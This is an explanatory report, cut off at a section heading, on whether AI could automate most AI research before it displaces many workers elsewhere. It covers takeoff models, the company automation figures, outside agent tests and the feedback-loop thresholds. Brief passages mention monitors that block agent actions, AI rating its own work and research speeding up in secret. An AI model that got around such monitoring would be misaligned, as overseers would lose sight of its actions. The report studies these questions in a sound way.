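# Automating AI research before broad job loss

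## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to do part of their research. AI research covers all the work of making better AI models: engineering, running experiments, preparing data and choosing what to study. The companies also sell these systems to banks, hospitals and call centres, where employment has changed little so far. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about whether AI will take over AI research or other work first, and about how long the second would take to follow.

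The claim is that AI could do most AI research before it displaces many workers in the rest of the economy. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a stark form of this claim. In its scenario, daily life goes on much as before while ten million AI researchers in a data centre improve the algorithms they run on. Less than a year later there are 300 million of them, smarter than people, and they start to automate everything else only at that point. Some insiders think the automation of AI research is close. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did not expect full automation in 2026 but thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a smaller model.

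### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine might help to make up its own programs. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't address whether AI research could be automated before broad job loss, because he started with a machine that could already do every desk job.

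Later work divided the process into separate tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, as an early formal treatment. Modeling tasks separately raises the question of which will be automated first, and this became an open dispute in 2025. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, defended the opposite order, partly on the ground that AI companies know their own work best.

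### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about this often defend one version of the claim and attack another.

The possible version of the claim is only that AI research could be automated before broad job loss. This could happen if AI is good at AI research but poor at most other work, or if it is good at both but firms outside the AI industry take years to adopt it.

The likely version of the claim is a forecast that AI research will be automated before broad job loss occurs. Someone can accept that this gap is possible and still reject the forecast. Erdil and Barnett, for example, grant that AI able to automate its own research might set off a rapid acceleration, but they judge it improbable.

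In the lasting version, the gap stays open for years. This version is the hardest to defend because automated research might itself close the gap. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, Toner, Beers and colleagues tie the length of the delay to how the new systems learn. If the systems need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world, effects outside the AI companies will lag. If they can learn a new job from a few examples, the lag could be short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues for the second possibility because automated researchers would not be limited to today's data-hungry algorithms. The 80,000 Hours scenario also counts against a lasting gap because its digital workers move into existing jobs faster than any earlier technology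 spread.

### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They might ask whether a new training technique would help, or what causes an odd behaviour in a model. They then design an experiment, which means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Next, they run the experiment. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines and needs people to watch for signs of failure and step in. Finally, they analyse the results and use them to develop the next round of ideas.

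Toner and colleagues sort the same work by job title. Research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and find ways to make them cheaper. According to the workshop report, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding, while setting direction and choosing among projects seemed hardest to automate. Rapid progress on coding therefore doesn't show how close AI is to doing the whole job.

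Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the standard US database of job tasks, divides the work more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Sources differ on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, and Chan and colleagues include research on safety. Someone who includes chip factories will expect full automation much later than someone who counts only software.

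### From assistance to self-sustaining acceleration

Writers on this subject often say "recursive self-improvement", and mean different things by it. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of Cunningham's team explain that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for progress with no human part in it. The team avoids it as a technical term and defines narrower ones. Their definitions of automatability and self-sustaining acceleration fit into a ladder of five rungs:

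| Rung | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Assistance | People do the research and AI helps. Uplift is how many times more a worker gets done with AI than without it. |
| Automatability | AI working alone could make advances at least as good as human researchers make, at equal cost. |
| Automation | AI actually does the research tasks that people did before. |
| Acceleration | AI capabilities improve at a faster rate. |
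| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps getting faster with no growth in people, computing power or other outside inputs. |

Reaching one rung doesn't guarantee reaching the next, as an imaginary company illustrates. Its typical project takes ten weeks: one to decide what to try and interpret the results, three to write code, and six to run experiments on its chips.

If a coding assistant cuts three weeks of work in a ten-week research project to one, the project takes eight weeks. That is uplift, but the research is not automatable, because the work would stop without the researchers. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of farming, where tractors multiply what a farmer can grow but the harvest would fall to zero without people.

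Suppose that a better model could run whole projects as well and as cheaply as the staff. The company might still keep its researchers, because a regulator requires human sign-off or because managers are slow to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues name regulation and slow diffusion as reasons why automatability does not imply automation. People disagree about how long such a delay would last inside an AI company. One forum poster thinks the gap between AI R&D being "99% automatable" and its being automated "will be approximately one day", because the company would already have handed over most of the work by then. A commenter objects that businesses shed staff slowly, and gives the example of property conveyancing, which people still do although software could do almost all of it.

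Now suppose the company does hand everything over. If the AI works at the same pace and price as the staff it replaced, a project still takes eight weeks, so automating the work has not sped up progress.

Then the AI speeds up until thinking and coding take almost no time, but the experiments still take six weeks. The company finishes a third more projects a year. This is an acceleration, but the pace then stays flat until the company buys more chips. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the other parts take up most of the time.

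Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition for the last rung. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Here the input is the level of efficiency and the output is the amount of new efficiency discovered each year, with outside inputs fixed and every feedback through better AI included. Acceleration sustains itself if this elasticity is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. At 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency doubles yearly discoveries, but they add to a base four times as large, so the percentage growth rate halves. At 1.2, the same rise multiplies yearly discoveries by about 5.3, and the growth rate goes up by about a third. The team's rough calibration puts the current elasticity below 1, though rising.

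The rungs of the ladder need not come in order, since the coding assistant sped up the company's projects long before AI could run one. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of researchers constant, so it can be met while people still work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

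Nothing on the ladder refers to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues make this explicit by separating narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value elsewhere. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms, so in their model AI research can take off while economic output does not. This supports only the version of the claim about what is possible. The team calls the clean split a strong simplification and thinks a narrow acceleration would plausibly also reach mathematics, coding in general and other work whose results are easy to check.

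### Measuring what happens to jobs

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI is technically able to do or speed up. It is a poor guide to how many people lose work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, for example, reports that GPT-5.2 has already matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remain muted. Adoption, the use of AI by firms in their ordinary work, is the step between exposure and lost jobs.

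Displacement means jobs lost, or never filled, because AI does the work. The unfilled jobs are easy to miss. If fifteen people leave a department of a hundred in a year and the firm replaces only five, ten jobs have gone without any dismissals. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) presents a theoretical labour market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. In this model, all displacement happens through hiring once AI costs about as much as a human worker. The US payroll records examined in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) are consistent with that result. The paper found no economy-wide displacement up to June 2026, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

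The unemployment rate and the employment-to-population ratio are headline statistics for the labour market as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the unemployment rate as the percentage of the labour force that is unemployed, where the labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The employment-to-population ratio is the number of people with jobs divided by the number of adults. According to OpenStax's *How Economists Define and Compute Unemployment Rate*, the US had 262.0 million people over 16 in November 2021, of whom 155.2 million had jobs and 6.9 million were unemployed. The unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent, and the employment-to-population ratio, calculated from these figures, was 59.2 per cent.

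If AI displaced a million of those workers and they all looked for new jobs but found none, the unemployment rate would rise to about 4.9 per cent. If they all stopped looking, they would leave the labour force, and the rate would barely move, from 4.24 to 4.27 per cent. The ratio would fall to 58.8 per cent in both cases, so it reflects job losses that the unemployment rate can miss.

Neither figure changes if the million find other work, so a steady unemployment rate is weak evidence that AI has displaced nobody. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes past displacement as largely self-correcting, because new tasks and occupations made up for automated ones, but it also cites evidence that new work has not always kept up over the past four decades. It fell short in the case of industrial robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more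 robot per thousand US workers lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points.

### Four combinations

The two questions have four possible combinations of answers. Deciding which one describes the world requires definitions of "most AI research" and "many jobs". Planned Obsolescence offers a usable test for research: whether the leading AI company's progress would slow by less than 25 per cent if it dismissed all its technical staff. Jobs have no equally neat test. On the 2021 figures, a fall of one percentage point in the US employment-to-population ratio would be about 2.6 million people, but the ratio doesn't show how many people moved to other work. Only counts by occupation would show that.

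| | Few jobs displaced | Many jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|
| People still essential to AI research | AI tools are everywhere in the AI companies, but progress would collapse without the staff. Outside, total employment holds up and the strain shows in the hiring of young people. This is roughly the United States in mid-2026. | Firms need far fewer clerks, support agents and other office workers, while AI companies still compete for researchers. Erdil and Barnett expect this to come first. |
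| AI does most AI research | AI companies could lose their researchers and hardly slow down. Their money goes to chips more than salaries. Elsewhere, people hold much the same jobs as before. This is the state that the claim predicts. | AI runs its own research and also does much of the work in other industries. Some displaced workers find new occupations; if too few do, the employment-to-population ratio falls. |

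The possible version of the claim is that the world could enter the state in the grid where AI does most AI research and few people have lost jobs. The likely version is that it will, and the lasting version is that it will stay there for years.

An outsider might not notice if AI took over AI research. Employment data can show whether AI has displaced many workers, but it would look the same whether people or AI were doing the research, so finding out takes evidence from inside the AI companies. Toner and colleagues think AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

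## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

AI companies began to publish evidence of how much AI research is done by AI in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now report how much code their models write, how much research the models lead and how many hours their agents run. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running programs and using other software. The figures have risen steeply this year, but they come from the companies that sell the models, and they measure very different things. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May, but by Anthropic's rating it led only 26 per cent of the research in August. When outsiders gave agents two real research questions, they found that the agents could do the engineering but still fail at the research.

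### Share of code

The 80 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and refers to merged code, meaning code that the company has accepted into its software. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. For Google, Chan and colleagues cite a figure that its parent company, Alphabet, published in 2026, which is 50 per cent of new code. The two percentages are hard to compare because new code is not the same as merged code, and because each percentage depends on whether the company credits AI with lines that an engineer began and AI finished.

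Even the figure for a single company varies by source. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a number ten points higher than the one on Anthropic's page. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production but gives no percentage.

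Anthropic also counts lines of code per engineer, and in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same page uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, which is a different comparison because output had already started to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

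Part of the increase is work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have had an engineer spend four years on them, so the fixes did not free four years of anyone's time for research.

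### How 80 per cent of the code can save 10 per cent of the time

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 12 hours writing code, 8 setting up and watching experiments, 12 studying results and deciding what to try next, and 8 attending meetings and writing reports. She produces 1,000 lines of code a week.

An agent then takes over 800 of those lines, the routine ones, which used to take her 6 of her 12 coding hours. The 200 difficult lines she keeps still take 6 hours, and she spends another 2 explaining to the agent what she wants and reading what it wrote. Coding now takes her 8 hours instead of 12. AI writes 80 per cent of her code and saves her 4 hours, or 10 per cent of her week.

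Next she asks the agent for a dashboard and some tidying-up she would never have done herself, which adds another 1,000 lines. AI has now written 1,800 of the 2,000 lines, or 90 per cent, and her output has doubled. She has saved no more time than before, and less if she reads the new code carefully.

The result depends heavily on how long the checking takes. If it took 6 hours instead of 2, the agent would save her nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has responded by having Claude also review every proposed change. When it ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

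The share of code written by AI can also understate what AI does. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours. The company says this would normally have taken two to three days. Such work adds almost nothing to a count of merged lines. If the imaginary researcher's agent also monitored her experiments and cut the time she spends on this from 8 hours a week to 2, her total saving would rise from 4 hours to 10, a quarter of her week, but AI's share of her code would stay the same.

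### Anthropic's automation index

A better measure would cover all the tasks in AI research, not only coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed one in September 2026, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI attached to its list of research tasks. The table gives the levels, with shares taken or calculated from figures in Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

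| Automation level (AL) | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does nothing, helps now and then, or speeds up parts of a task that a person drives | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
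| AL5, "autonomous" | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

In February the share at the "leads" level was below 1 per cent. The August figure of 26 per cent still measures work that a person supervises, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without that share of its research staff.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. iProfesional's *Anthropic midió cuánto trabajo hace Claude y ya llega al 26%* reports that the sample contained about 15,000 tasks from July 2026, which the company grouped into 542 categories. Anthropic's own models then rated how far AI had automated the work. The company acknowledges that having AI evaluate work done by AI is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its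 AI R&D work*. Written records may also give AI too much credit, because an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher can reject a bad idea without writing anything down.

The underlying change may also have been smaller than the jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent makes it look. The figure counts only work that AI "leads", and excludes work on which it "collaborates". Suppose a rater says that AI leads a task once it does 75 per cent of it, and AI's part in every task grows from 70 to 76 per cent. The share of work that AI leads would rise from zero to 100 per cent, though AI does only slightly more than before. Real tasks are much less uniform than that, but about two-thirds of Anthropic's research is at the level just below "leads", so modest improvements could push the figure up quickly again.

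Still, the index is more informative than the share of code written by AI, because its scale applies to planning and analysis as well as programming. Outsiders may soon be able to check it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and they would monitor these figures among others.

### Choosing the next step

Judgement is harder to measure than coding or running experiments, but Anthropic has tried to measure it too. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored badly on a test, and found 129 in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether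 the model or the researcher had the better idea.

The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. With only 129 cases, chance could move each percentage by about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. If a researcher makes a bad choice at one decision in ten and Claude does better at 64 per cent of those, Claude has beaten the researcher at about 6 per cent of all decisions. The test didn't measure how Claude would have done at the other nine in ten, where it might have replaced a good choice with a bad one. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing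 one model with the next.

### Agent hours and the "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures AI's contribution by effort. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the tenth who use it most use more than $7,000.

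eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher might set four agents on the same problem, keep the best answer and throw away the rest. That would quadruple the agent hours and yield one answer.

Anthropic has a similar ratio. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published on 16 October, found that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The two ratios cover different groups of staff and different kinds of agent use, so they don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI. The paper also found that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so past some point, more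 agent hours may mainly mean more output that no one has read.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research task, using Epoch AI's list. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but planning would be a small share even if agents did much of it, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Choosing an experiment takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it.

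According to the same report, OpenAI's researchers have been posting fewer requests for help in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. This evidence is more modest but harder to inflate, and it suggests that agents have taken over a real part of the work, though only troubleshooting.

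On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is modest, because a person still chooses the task, defines it and steers the work. In OpenAI's data, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the few days mentioned in the definition. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

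Anthropic reports better results. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would take, while Anthropic sorted them by how loosely the problem was specified, so the results are not good evidence that Claude needs much less help than OpenAI's agents. Each company also relied on an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded.

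### Tests by outsiders

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed outside test, which was designed to avoid two weaknesses in earlier ones. Most benchmarks measure whether an agent can improve a fixed score, which leaves out deciding what to study and what would count as an answer. Other tests involve submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is erratic. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the one that gets in.

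Kirgis and colleagues instead found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each team's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, additional money for computing power and full access to the web. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

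The human experts rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those the human researchers had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. In the other study, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The AI reviewers available to the agents raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a good researcher might have started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

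The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline, ask for clearer writing and deal with similar practical matters. Of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about their expectations, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

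Two papers are a small sample, and Opus 4.8 is no longer the newest model. The graders also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But when the team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one company's model.

Anthropic's best results come from a different kind of task. It regularly gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another project, agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a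 week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic describes the supervision project as end-to-end, open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues group it with the benchmarks, because people had chosen the problem and the agents could check their progress against a score. Their argument is stronger. The agents designed their own experiments, but they could use the score to see which ones had worked, whereas the two agents given NeurIPS questions had no score to use.

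Whether this matters for automating AI research depends on how much of that research can be scored. Anthropic argues that a great deal of it can, in effect, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended questions. If Anthropic is right, AI could take over most AI research even if NeurIPS reviewers would still reject the papers it writes.

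*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 26 October 2026) describes a more recent outside test, which used the newest models but is less directly about AI research. Staff at Epoch AI gave models tasks that the institute does regularly, from graphic design to planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65 per cent. In February, a colleague had tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed them all. A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the institute's work, since a person may still need to redo a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements.

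### Better measures

Epoch AI made its own task list because the standard US job database was too coarse. The database's entry for computer research scientists starts with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any of these scientists' work. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI could plausibly automate one part much earlier than the other. It was especially careful with tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method.

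A company could use the list to survey its researchers about each task, or to sort the records of what its agents do, as OpenAI has begun to do. But the list describes how people do AI research today. AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as summarising results in a memo for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways the list leaves out. Epoch AI also calls its own ratings quite subjective, so two companies that report the same level on this scale may not mean the same thing by it.

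Chan and colleagues would rely less on ratings. They propose fourteen measures, several of which use information that a company already has or could collect with modest effort. The table lists six of the fourteen, the change in each that would suggest automation, and the reason each is not enough by itself.

| What to measure | What would suggest automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
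| Researchers' time, logged by software | Less time on coding and experiments, more on checking AI's work | A new phase of a project |
| Use of computing power | A larger share goes to running AI models inside the company | Models that cost more to run |
| Spending | Computing power takes a growing share of the research budget | Larger training runs |
| Number of researchers | The company employs fewer | A shortage of money |
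| Permissions | AI may take more actions without human approval | Laxer management |
| High-stakes decisions | AI has a larger part in choosing research programmes, training runs and releases | Staff who answer the survey differently |

Computing power's share of research spending can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on computing power for research and $1 billion on researchers, so computing power takes 80 per cent of the budget. If the company doubles its spending on computing power to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89 per cent, although AI has not taken over any of the researchers' work. If researchers had also almost stopped writing code, according to the time logs, automation would be a much more likely explanation for the rise.

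Staff surveys, another of the fourteen measures, are cheap, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to the organisation's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from them.

Anthropic now publishes some information of the kind that Chan and colleagues want. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, and people reviewed roughly 50 of the most serious cases a week. These safety checks don't measure how often the agents' research is wrong. To measure that, Chan and colleagues propose that companies trace defects in code and analyses back to AI and compare the defect rate under different amounts of human review.

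*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also criticises the published figures because the companies have not said what value of any figure would lead them to limit the use of AI in research.

One of the fourteen proposals comes close to directly testing whether AI research still needs people. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI. If the mixed teams do clearly better than AI alone, people still add something. If they do no better across a wide range of tasks, including the choice of what to study, a company could probably lose its researchers without slowing down much. Such experiments are expensive because they need skilled researchers who could be doing other work, and the results depend on how good those researchers are and which tasks the experimenters choose.

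## Working out whether AI makes AI research faster

AI can do a large share of the work at an AI company without making its models improve faster. Slow experiments can still delay projects, and research tends to get harder because people find the easy improvements first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. An AI company could automate half its research and need the entire gain just to keep improving its models at the same rate.

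Faster progress therefore depends on how much further improvement each improvement in AI leads to. Cunningham and colleagues split this into quantities that people outside the AI companies can at least try to estimate.

### The core feedback loop

In Cunningham and colleagues' model without AI, researchers improve the algorithms, and past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. AI adds what they call the core feedback loop. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same chips, the more capable AI adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort makes the algorithms more efficient still.

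Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises yearly discoveries by more than 1 per cent. Part of that rise, *d*, is the direct effect of earlier discoveries on new ones. The rest comes through AI, and its size is the product of three elasticities:

- *c* is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.
- *e* is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1 per cent.
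- *p* is the percentage rise in yearly discoveries when research effort rises by 1 per cent.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

*d* + (*p* × *e* × *c*) > 1.

As long as *d* is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

[*p* / (1 − *d*)] × *e* × *c* > 1.

*p* / (1 − *d*) is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency ends up higher when research effort is 1 per cent higher. It shrinks if ideas get harder to find. While progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without measuring *p* and *d* separately.

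The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The team defines capability so that *e* is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point.

The team sets the return to research at 1 because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. It sets *c* at 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores against the logarithm of the computing power used to train them, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the product of the three terms exceeds 1 only if *e* is above 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that each ECI point must add more than about 15 per cent to research effort.

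At this threshold, each doubling of a company's algorithmic efficiency leads to another. The first doubling adds 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15.4 per cent, compounded continuously, research effort also doubles. With a return to research of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency again.

The team's estimate of the actual gain is lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that uplift is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only 48 per cent. That extra effort raises efficiency by another 48 per cent, then 25 per cent, then 13, and the effect dies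 away. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points.

### How far to trust the calibration

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. This table keeps the assumption that research effort triples every year and changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
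|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the team's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All three gains come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of making a model, while the other two cover only its initial training. If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent a point is already enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and effort may well be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

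The value of 6.5 has better support, but it rests on the assumption that more efficient algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. Some evidence suggests that recent algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would bring no benefit until the company could do a larger run. Cunningham and colleagues counter that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and could look for different ones if their supply of chips stopped growing.

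There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, and the 9 per cent figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also treats a fourfold gain in people's work as a fourfold gain in research effort, although research also needs chips. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company's people account for a third of its research effort, the gain falls to about 3 per cent per point.

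Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the response, using what companies spend. Older studies imply that one extra ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the AI. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Even at the top of the range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At the bottom, even spending the whole budget would not be enough. No AI company publishes this share.

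The team nevertheless thinks the response is getting stronger. An average over 16 points gives the early models, which helped researchers little, the same weight as the latest ones, which help them a lot. It points out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest point could therefore be worth much more than 9 per cent, even if that average is right.

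The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could help with the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely.

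Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a similar threshold using a different model, in which gains from AI compete with the growing difficulty of research. In this model, a company can progress rapidly by adding chips or staff, so rapid progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Such a loop can also start too slowly for anyone to notice, and it can span more than one company. If each of two companies gets back 0.6 of any improvement through its own research and another 0.5 through what it learns from the other, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because the total, 1.1, is above 1.

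### How much faster researchers work

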